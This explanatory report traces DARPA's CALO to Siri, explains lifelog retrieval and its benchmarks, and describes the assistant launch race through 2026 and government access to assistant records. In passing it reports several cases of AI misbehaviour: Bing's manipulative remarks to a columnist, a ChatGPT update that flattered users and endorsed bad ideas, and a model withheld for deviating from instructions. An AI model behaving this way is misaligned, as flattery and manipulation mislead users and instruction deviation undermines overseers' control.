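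### From CALO to Siri

The documented path from DARPA to a mass-market assistant begins with Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) rather than with LifeLog, though the same office was responsible for both. It started PAL in 2003. Most of the work went to SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, which named its project CALO, for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. DARPA gave SRI an initial $22 million and gave Carnegie Mellon University $7 million for a smaller assistant called RADAR. Later accounts usually mention about $150 million over five years and more than 300 researchers at some 25 universities and companies, but they don't always make clear whether the $150 million covers CALO alone or all of PAL.

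CALO ran on an office worker's computer. It linked emails, files and people to projects, gathered documents for meetings and proposed times for them. It could also transcribe a meeting and pick out the tasks people had agreed to do. Much of this overlapped with MyLifeBits, but CALO was meant to learn from its user and then act. If a user kept choosing afternoon slots, for example, the scheduling software gave more weight to afternoons in its next proposals.

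The annual tests focused on that learning. After people had used CALO for a set period, evaluators asked two versions of it the same questions, one that kept what it had learned during the period and one that did not. A difference in their scores would come from learning in use, not from knowledge programmers had built in beforehand. The comparison could not show whether CALO saved its users time.

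CALO and LifeLog were two programmes that DARPA ran at the same time, and CALO continued for years after LifeLog ended, although it is sometimes described as LifeLog under another name. In its LifeLog notice, DARPA looked forward to systems that learn from experience, explain their actions and cope with surprises, and SRI described CALO's goals in much the same terms. The US Army later adopted some of PAL's learning software for Command Post of the Future, a system that officers use to plan and follow operations.

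SRI spun off Siri as a company in December 2007. Its founders were Dag Kittlaus, a former Motorola manager; Adam Cheyer, CALO's former chief architect; and Tom Gruber, a specialist in representing knowledge in computers. They released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company that April, reportedly for about $200 million, and launched Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011.

Cheyer brought years of experience from CALO, along with the idea of a single assistant that could use many services on a person's behalf. Siri was a much narrower product that matched a spoken request to one of a limited set of tasks, such as booking a table or calling a taxi, and sent the details to a web service to carry it out. Its design drew on Active, a framework that Didier Guzzoni and Cheyer had developed at SRI for building assistants from models of small subject areas. Siri's speech recognition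 came from Nuance, a company with roots in an earlier SRI spin-off. Apple has not published Siri's source code, so outsiders can't check how much of it, if any, came from CALO.

US law generally lets research institutes own and license what they invent with federal money, while the government keeps a right to use the inventions. SRI could therefore build a business on defence-funded research without giving the Pentagon control of the product. It is fair to say that part of the research behind Siri began as a Pentagon project, but this is not evidence that the Pentagon could hear what iPhone users said to Siri.

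### How lifelog search works

Siri could set a reminder but could not tell users when they had last eaten at a particular restaurant. Finding such moments in a lifelog remained a research problem that became much easier once researchers had models that connect pictures with words.

A modern lifelog usually starts with a wearable camera that takes a picture about every 30 seconds, while other devices record location and heart rate. Software discards blurred images and labels the rest with a time and place. It may then group neighbouring pictures that seem to belong to one activity, so that a two-hour dinner becomes a single event instead of 240 pictures.

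Researchers disagree about this grouping. *The State-of-the-Art in Lifelog Retrieval* (Tran, Bailer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a growing trend that helps with questions about long activities. *MemoriEase 3.0* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the images separate because a group can combine images with different meanings and lead the search to the wrong image.

The next step is to index the pictures by meaning. Most systems use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, or a similar one. Its developers trained one network to turn images into lists of numbers and another to do the same for text, adjusting both until a picture and its caption produced similar lists. Such a list is called an embedding. To compare a query *q* with an image *x*, the software calculates the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

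cos(*q*, *x*) = (*q* · *x*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*x*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their magnitudes. A value near 1 means that the embeddings point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. A search for "a relaxing afternoon with friends" can therefore find a suitable picture that nobody has labelled, which removes much of the filing work that burdened Bell.

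When a user types a query, the software applies any limits on time or place, then ranks the remaining images by this score. A question such as "How many times did I have a picnic by the sea?" needs another step. MemoriEase, a system developed mainly at Dublin City University, retrieves 30 to 50 images, ranks their descriptions by relevance and gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer. If the search misses one of the picnics, the model will probably give the wrong number.

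### How well it works

The Lifelog Search Challenge, held every year since 2018, tests these systems in live competition. Since 2022 the teams have searched the same 18 months of one person's life, from January 2019 to June 2020, in about 725,000 images. In one type of task they look for a particular moment and receive another clue every 30 seconds. If a team finds it after *t* seconds of the 300 allowed and has made *w* wrong submissions, its score is

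max(0, 100 − 50 × *t*/300 − 10 × *w*)

The median time for a correct answer in 2024 was 132 seconds. A team that took that long and made one mistake would score 68. In a second type of task, teams answer questions in writing, and in a third, they submit as many examples as possible of something like wearing a red football shirt.

Allie Tran and colleagues report these results for expert users, most of whom had helped to build the systems:

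| Year | Competing entries | Moments found | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 78% | Different format |
| 2023 | 14 | 87% | 78% |
| 2024 | 35 | 68% | 78% |

Several teams entered more than one version of their system in 2024, and the moments had fewer matching images than in 2023, so the decline that year doesn't show that the technology got worse. No one solved the task whose clue compared a meeting room to the Starship Enterprise, a comparison that misled both people and software.

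Finding every example was much harder than finding one. Average scores for finding every example were below 23 out of 100 in 2024. The scoring rewards completeness, so a team that found 20 of 100 relevant images and submitted 10 wrong ones would score 16.

In 2025 the challenge attracted 12 systems and 21 participants. MEMORIA won, ahead of SnapSeek and MemoriEase. The best teams found all six moments, but the leading teams answered only four of the six questions. One question asked for the name of the salesperson who had sold the lifelogger a Japanese car. Quang-Linh Tran and colleagues first wrongly submitted the showroom's name. Their operator then scrolled through images from the visit, spotted a name tag on a table and entered the name in the last second. No other team answered the question correctly, and the score reflects the operator's reasoning as much as the software.

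Evaluations run by NTCIR, a Japanese programme for testing search technology, suggest that systems do worse without an operator. At NTCIR-18 in 2025, an automatic version of MemoriEase found 369 of 1,995 relevant images, about 18 per cent, and answered 8 of 24 questions. These figures are not directly comparable with those of the live challenge, because the tasks and scoring differ. *LifeIR at the NTCIR-18 Lifelog-6 Task* (Chen, Li and Bi, 2025) describes a method that improved precision, the share of retrieved images that were relevant. The method added images from the same events to the initial results and used a model that handles both images and text to remove poor matches.

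Like the contestants, an investigator going through a suspect's lifelog would be searching a life they did not live, which Allie Tran and colleagues note makes events harder to interpret. But the investigator would have more to work with, because the competition organisers blur faces and most readable text and remove private material. Neither competition tests whether software can infer a person's goals, which was the most ambitious part of DARPA's plan.

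The published scores also come from older models. Some of the 2024 systems used GPT-3.5, and MemoriEase used OpenAI's o1 in 2025, so current models might do better on the same tasks. The 2026 challenge, held in Amsterdam in June, set 24 tasks on the same data. According to *Introduction to the 9th Annual Lifelog Search Challenge, LSC'26* (Tran, Bailer and colleagues, 2026), the organisers expect to replace this data with a record of at least four years. NTCIR was due to release its latest results to the teams in October 2026, before a conference in December.

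## How have launches of commercial assistants driven the race?

Technology companies have competed through assistants since 2011, when Apple launched Siri and gave its rivals a product to match. People can reach almost everything else on a computer through an assistant, so the company whose assistant they ask first influences which other businesses they reach. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to find a hotel may never see Google's search page or the advertisements on it.

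Many founders and investors also expect a feedback loop in which a good assistant attracts users, their use produces data and revenue, and the company uses both to build a better model that attracts more users. If every step worked, a company that fell behind would find it harder each month to catch up, so it would have to respond to a rival's launch.

### The first wave, 2011–2016

Google answered Siri with Google Now in mid-2012. Microsoft introduced Cortana in April 2014, Amazon introduced Alexa that November, and Google announced Google Assistant in May 2016.

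Each company had a different business to protect. Google earned most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a spoken answer leaves little room for advertisements. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a Senate antitrust panel in 2011 that Siri was serious competition in search, though he had a motive to exaggerate because he was defending Google against complaints that it was a monopoly. Microsoft had largely missed the move to smartphones and risked losing its place as the main way people used computers. Amazon's own phone had just failed, so it could reach mobile shoppers only through devices that Apple and Google controlled. It put Alexa in a home speaker instead.

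These assistants stalled for much the same reason. Each could do only a limited set of tasks, and engineers had to build every one. John Burkey, a former Apple engineer, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that adding a few phrases to Siri could mean rebuilding its whole database, which might take six weeks. Most people used the assistants to set timers, play music and check the weather, which earned the companies almost nothing. Amazon's devices business, which includes Alexa, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Heavier use gave the companies more speech recordings to learn from but did little to widen what the assistants could do, so the feedback loop between use and improvement never started. Microsoft withdrew the Cortana app from Windows in 2023.

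### ChatGPT and Google's alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Developers had been able to pay for similar OpenAI models for months, but ChatGPT added a chat window that anyone could use and a model trained to hold a conversation. It had a million users in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023.

Google could have launched a similar product earlier. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and it had its own chatbot model, LaMDA, which it let outsiders try only in a limited form. In December 2022, Google's managers told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would hurt the company more than a start-up, because people trusted Google's search results. Chat answers also threatened the advertising that funded the rest of the business. But ChatGPT made waiting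 risky too. The *New York Times* reported that month that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI products.

### Bing and Bard

Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI since 2019, announced a further investment in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. It then invited journalists to a 7 February event to see a version of its Bing search engine built on an OpenAI model. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, though only selected testers could use it.

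In one of Google's promotional examples, Bard wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had done this with a telescope in Chile in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, the day of a Google presentation in Paris that offered little new. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 per cent that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Google did not open Bard to the public in the United States and Britain until 21 March.

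Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, but observers took about a week to notice them. The new Bing had given several wrong figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's quarterly results. Early users then found that it behaved strangely in long conversations. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and on 17 February it limited each conversation to five exchanges.

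Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. But by the end of 2023, Bing's worldwide share of searches was 3.4 per cent, less than one point higher than before the launch, according to the measurement firm StatCounter. The launch had a larger effect on Google, which merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released its Gemini models in December.

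OpenAI declared its own code red less than three years after Google did. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and within two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. R1 roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's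 weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it on their own machines.

By 27 January DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's US download chart. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost 17 per cent of its value that day, or about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. Investors feared that if a good model cost little to train, developers would need fewer chips. The $5.6 million figure that many of them cited was DeepSeek's estimate of the chip rental for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. It excluded staff, earlier experiments and the additional training that produced R1. Cheaper models can also increase demand for chips, because people use the models more. By the end of June Nvidia's shares had passed their previous record, and the largest technology companies had raised their spending plans.

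Within days, Altman praised R1 and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI had announced the reasoning model o3-mini in December and launched it on 31 January, about when planned, so R1 did not cause the launch. OpenAI's decisions to give free users access to o3-mini and, a week later, to show more of the model's reasoning look more like responses to DeepSeek, whose app already offered a reasoning model for free and showed its reasoning. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first downloadable language models since 2019.

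### From chatbots to agents

An agent may work for hours and use thousands of times as many tokens as a chatbot answering a question, so one programmer who pays for an agent can bring in more revenue than many chatbot users. Anthropic introduced its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May.

By late 2026 the companies were also selling agents for personal use. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI presented its always-on agents, dots, as a rival to Meta's Muse. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each dot has its own computer in the cloud. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user recently bought has dropped $300 in price, checks the shop's policy and asks for a refund once the user approves.

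The audience is still small. ABC Color's *OpenAI amplía a Europa Dots* (2026) reports that Muse has passed 600,000 daily users in the United States, and lists Google's Gemini Spark and the open-source OpenClaw among the competitors. But an agent may keep its users better than a chatbot does, because it learns how a person works and someone who switches to a rival has to start again. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* notes that users cannot delete single memories from a dot and must delete the whole agent to clear its memory.

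### The launches of late 2026

In 2026 the intervals between rivals' launches shrank to days. The November dates in the table come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The last column shows the days since another company's most recent launch in the table.

| Date | Company | Launch | Days since a rival's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, first customers | – |
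| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | dots and GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, limited access | 1 |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, selected cyber defenders | 29 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, general release | 1 |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 3 |
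| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 4 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 1 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 1 |

A short interval between launches is weak evidence, on its own, that one caused the other. Nobody can train a frontier model in a day, although a company can choose when to release a finished one. Launches are also very frequent. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between January and 18 November. If those launches had fallen at random, about half would still have come within a week of a rival's. The true share would be somewhat lower, because the newspaper counts versions launched together as separate models.

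Prices and announcements are better evidence. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic cut the price of its top public model by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, also a fifth below its predecessor's. OpenAI claimed that the model scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, points out that OpenAI chose the test conditions and left out nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable. But OpenAI plainly had Anthropic in mind. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Manya Saini and Wang, 2026) likewise describes Opus 5.5 as an attempt to keep pace with GPT-6 Astra.

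A lead now lasts weeks at most. GPT-4, by contrast, led Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, from spring 2023 until March 2024. On 28 October 2026 Google announced that Carbon had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 59 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook it about two weeks later with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google opened Carbon to everyone the day after Fable 5.2 launched, so most customers could never use Carbon while it led.

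### Do launches win users?

No first-wave assistant earned revenue from nearly as many people as use ChatGPT, and most of ChatGPT's users arrived long after its 2022 launch. The figures below are OpenAI's own, collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Date | People using ChatGPT each week |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
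| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | more than 900 million |
| August 2026 | more than 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

New models do not reliably speed up this growth. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report by The Information that ChatGPT neared a billion users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. Growth had slowed in autumn 2025, after many users disliked GPT-5 and competition increased. In August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, OpenAI decided to give free users unlimited text chats. The jump of 200 million users followed that autumn. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the price mattered as much as the model.

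Google and Meta can offer their assistants through products that people already use. Google announced in August 2026 that a billion people a month used its Gemini app, and Meta reported more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026) notes that these figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which are weekly. Someone who opens an assistant once a month counts towards the monthly total but towards only one of the four or so weekly totals.

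### How far do conversations improve models?

User data helped make ChatGPT possible, but OpenAI needed surprisingly little of it. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used tens of thousands of prompts to train a model to follow instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models, so OpenAI could see from them what people ask for. About 40 contractors judged what a good answer looks like, writing examples and ranking the model's attempts. People preferred the resulting small model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

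Usage data is most valuable when a user's reaction shows clearly whether the model succeeded. In 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor reported that it had retrained its code-suggestion model using data on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

Ordinary conversations give a weaker signal, because people may like an answer that is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained one of ChatGPT's models, in part by giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later concluded that the ratings had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

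DeepSeek's success is further evidence against a strong data loop. The company had few users before R1, and it improved the model's reasoning with problems whose answers software could check. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' conversations by default, so some of their highest-paying customers contribute little training data. No major developer appears to have published a comparison of a frontier model trained with and without users' conversations, so outsiders cannot measure the total effect.

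### Does use pay for the next model?

OpenAI has the most users, but The Information reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue by selling to businesses. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying customers, about one for every twelve weekly users. Anthropic has a far smaller public following, and Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

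Outsiders cannot check that comparison properly. OpenAI has filed its accounts with the US regulator only confidentially, and press figures for its revenue vary widely. The Information gave a forecast of $25 billion for 2026, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that subscriptions and other recurring sales were running at almost $70 billion a year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) adds that Anthropic reports gross sales, which makes its revenue look larger beside that of companies that report net sales. Gross sales include the reseller's share of what customers pay.

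Anthropic disclosed its finances in a prospectus filed in October 2026, before selling shares. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, and media reports put the third at $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) found that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in those nine months.

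More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This explains why a company would fear missing a launch, but it somewhat overstates the danger, because many customers move to the newest Claude when it appears. The figure doesn't show how many would have left for a rival if Anthropic had released nothing.

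Anthropic's revenue has begun to cover its computing costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue, down from 201 per cent a year earlier. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that to an accounting charge that grew as investors valued the company more highly.

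But developing future models takes much more money than customers have paid so far. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Investors make up the difference. Anthropic's share offering in November totalled about $93.5 billion, and seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought about $26 billion more. Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it. A successful launch therefore pays for the next model largely by persuading investors that sales will keep growing.

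### What a launch gives to governments

A public launch lets every intelligence service examine a model on the same day as everyone else. An analyst in Moscow or Tehran may need a foreign phone number or a false name to open an account, but an intelligence service can supply both. Its staff can then measure how well the model translates a dialect, writes malicious code or summarises captured documents. With R1, they could also copy the model and run it on a classified network, where DeepSeek could neither see their queries nor withdraw the model.

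An AI company's own government can also become a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell versions of their models to US agencies, including some for classified work.

In 2026 companies began to restrict access to some of their best models' capabilities. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations it has vetted. A foreign intelligence service that tests Fable may therefore underestimate what Mythos can do. Google gave Carbon to selected cyber defenders 13 days before its general release, and FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026) reports that Google also took part in voluntary testing by the US government before release. Such testing can let the US government learn about some American models before its rivals do.

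### Do companies or states set the pace?

Launches of commercial assistants suggest that competition between companies has driven the race more than foreign armies or spy agencies have. Google reorganised its laboratories in response to ChatGPT, and OpenAI set other projects aside in response to Gemini 3. The four companies that spend the most plan to invest several times the published US intelligence budget in 2026, mostly to serve paying customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

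The best evidence against this view comes from June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for nearly three weeks over security concerns. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company, and that a US official credited export controls with making Anthropic cooperate. OpenAI then delayed its own next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after talks with the government. Axios put "voluntary" in quotation marks when it described that delay. Three weeks is longer than all but one of the intervals in the table of launches, so a government that can impose such a delay can decide which company leads for a time.

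Rivalry between states also affects the pace of the race when governments choose not to intervene. President Trump at first left AI companies largely alone to preserve America's lead over China, according to Axios. American companies were free to race partly because their government saw their speed as a national advantage. US export controls, by contrast, have limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips since 2022. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier anyway, but it doesn't show how much further the company would have got without the controls.

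Companies have also chosen to slow down. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it deviated too often from its instructions in tests. Less than a day after that decision became public, OpenAI still presented dots, which ran on the older GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence suggests that competition between companies explains most of the timing of launches and much of the spending, while governments can interrupt both when they believe a model threatens security. That power may grow, since in mid-2026 Chinese officials discussed with the country's leading technology companies whether to restrict foreign access to China's best models, and US officials were considering similar limits on Chinese access to American ones.

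## What do assistants record, and can governments obtain it?

Assistants record most of what people type, say or show to them, and the companies behind them usually keep it for weeks or years. US investigators with the right legal papers can obtain these records from a company, and some already do. The public can't tell whether intelligence agencies collect them too.

### What an assistant keeps

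ChatGPT and its rivals send each prompt and any attached photograph or spreadsheet to their companies' servers. Each company saves the conversation so that the user can return to it. It also keeps account details, such as an email address, payment records and the IP addresses used to log in.

Under the companies' 2025 policies, OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months unless the user changed the setting. It kept conversations for up to three years if its human reviewers had read them. Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if the user let it train on them.

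A court can override these limits. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted. That requirement stopped applying to new conversations in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Since 2025 the main assistants have also been able to carry information from one conversation to the next. The software condenses old conversations into notes about the user and gives the model those notes before it answers. Remarks scattered over a year can become a short profile of someone's job, health and family, which an investigator could read in a minute.

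Spoken requests leave a recording, a transcript or both. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their recordings off its servers.

Agents take in more data than chatbots because they need access to whatever they are working on. Operator, an agent that OpenAI introduced in January 2025, took screenshots of each web page to use the browser, and OpenAI could keep the screenshots for up to 90 days after the user deleted them. An agent with access to an email account can also read messages from people who have never used an assistant.

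### How this compares with LifeLog

DARPA's 2003 notice for LifeLog, a later cancelled project to record a person's whole life, listed the data the system should take in and what the software should infer from it. The table compares each item with what a current assistant can get.

| LifeLog | A current assistant |
|---|---|
| What the user sees, hears and feels, from wearable sensors | Photos, speech and live video that the user shares; no sense of touch |
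| Position, direction and movement | Rough location from the internet address; exact location with permission |
| Physical state, from medical sensors | What users say about their health, and any records or fitness data they connect |
| Email, calendar, messages and online purchases | Accounts that the user connects, and whatever an agent opens |
| Phone calls and voicemail | Usually nothing, though some phones transcribe calls |
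| Scanned letters and faxes | Any document the user photographs or uploads |
| Broadcasts, books, newspapers and websites | Pages that an agent or AI browser opens |
| Routines, habits and relationships | Notes drawn from past conversations |
| Preferences, plans and goals | Often stated outright in a prompt |

Assistants record less of daily life than LifeLog would have, but they record a person's goals more directly. LifeLog's software would have had to infer those goals from taxi rides and calendar entries, while people tell an assistant that they want to leave their job or their husband.

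LifeLog and assistants also differ in how people consent. DARPA's Jan Walker said LifeLog was for people who agreed to be monitored, according to CBS News. An assistant's users agree to its terms, but many never read them, and a new feature can change what the company collects after they sign up.

LifeLog's purpose was partly military. Officials hoped it would improve commanders' memories and tailor training to each person, although the defence analyst John Pike told reporters he could more easily see why Big Brother would want it than how the military would use it. By contrast, companies that sell assistants keep conversations to run and improve their products.

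The most important difference for government access is who holds the data. DARPA left bidders to propose how to store it, and wanted them to provide tools that let users find out why the system had behaved as it did and correct its descriptions. With an assistant, the company holds most of the records, so investigators can seek them from the company without touching the user's computer, and the user may not find out.

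### Recall and wearable recorders

Microsoft Recall, announced in May 2024 for a new class of Windows computers, comes closest to recording everything someone does on screen. It takes a screenshot every few seconds if something has changed and indexes the text in it, so that the user can search for a half-remembered page or message. Microsoft stressed that the screenshots stayed on the computer.

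Security researchers objected that this protected users from Microsoft but not from a thief or an abusive partner. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that the first version stored the text in an ordinary database that other programs could read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that copied the text. Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft for an explanation, and in June 2024 Microsoft postponed the release a few days before it was due.

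In the redesigned version, Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and it requires a face, fingerprint or PIN before it shows anything. It encrypts the pictures, and a filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft released this version in April 2025, but journalists' tests found that the filter still missed some card numbers. The messaging app Signal began blocking Recall the next month because Recall also stores messages from the people its users write to. In January 2026 the news site Windows Central reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for another way to use the idea.

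Wearable recorders capture in-person conversations. In July 2025 Amazon agreed to buy Bee, which sold a $50 wristband that listens through the day and produces summaries and reminders. Bee said it discarded the audio and kept the transcript. In December Meta bought Limitless, whose pendant worked much like Bee's wristband and whose earlier product, Rewind, had recorded everything on a Mac's screen. The wearer chooses to record, but people nearby may not know. About a dozen US states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording.

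Police who want someone's Recall pictures need the computer and a way to unlock it, but if a wearable sends its transcripts to the company, they may only need to serve a warrant on that company.

### The people who listened

In 2019 journalists revealed that people were listening to recordings from Amazon, Google and Apple's voice assistants, which most users thought only a computer heard. Bloomberg reported in April that thousands of Amazon staff and contractors were transcribing and labelling Alexa recordings. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor, 153 of which had started without anyone saying the wake phrase. Later that month a contractor told the *Guardian* that Siri's reviewers heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex.

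To correct the software's mistakes, the companies needed people to check what users had said. Google said that reviewers heard about 0.2 per cent of recordings, and Apple said less than 1 per cent, but neither had told users plainly about the reviews. Both companies suspended the reviews and later limited them to users who opted in. Amazon let users opt out of review.

The lawsuits took years. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million a year later. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In July 2025 a judge in Seattle allowed a class action over Alexa recordings to go ahead. Amazon had paid $25 million in 2023 to settle a separate US government complaint that it kept children's recordings too long.

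Human review continued after 2019. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, reported that contractors in Kenya were labelling intimate videos from Meta's camera glasses. These reports showed that the companies held private recordings, some made by accident, that a government could ask for. None of the reports showed a company passing recordings to an intelligence agency.

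### Legal routes in the United States

US authorities have four main ways to make a company hand over user data.

| Route | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, an agency or a grand jury | Name, address, payment and login details |
| Warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Conversations, files and recordings |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Limited information about an account holder, but no content |
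| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under procedures that a secret court reviews each year | Communications of a foreigner abroad, including content |

A national security letter can forbid the company from telling the user about it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court in the table, can also approve surveillance of a specific person inside the United States if there is probable cause to think they are working for a foreign power.

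Police have used warrants to seek assistants' records for about a decade. In 2017, Amazon gave Arkansas prosecutors Alexa recordings in a murder case after the defendant agreed. In October 2025, Forbes described what it believed to be the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A suspected administrator of a child abuse site had told an undercover agent about some of his prompts, and investigators tried to identify him by asking OpenAI who had typed them.

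Investigators can also obtain material without going through the company. The FBI seized documents that Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, had prepared with Claude, and in February 2026 a New York judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect them. A user's opponents in a private lawsuit can also seek records from OpenAI, which accepts valid civil requests and tells the user first where it legally can (OpenAI, 2026).

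### PRISM and Section 702

PRISM was the NSA's name for its collection of foreigners' communications from US internet companies. The *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* revealed it in June 2013, using slides from Edward Snowden that named nine services, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. One slide described collection "directly from the servers", and many readers concluded that the NSA could search the companies' computers at will. The companies denied this.

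A US oversight board that examined PRISM in 2014 described a narrower process, in which the government sent a company specific identifiers, such as a foreign suspect's email address, and the company had to supply the communications to and from each one. PRISM did not include the secret tapping of the links between Google's data centres.

Section 702 is the legal basis for PRISM. The agencies had 349,823 targets under it in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI and other agencies can later search the stored messages for an American's name. The main dispute in Congress has been whether they should need a warrant to do so.

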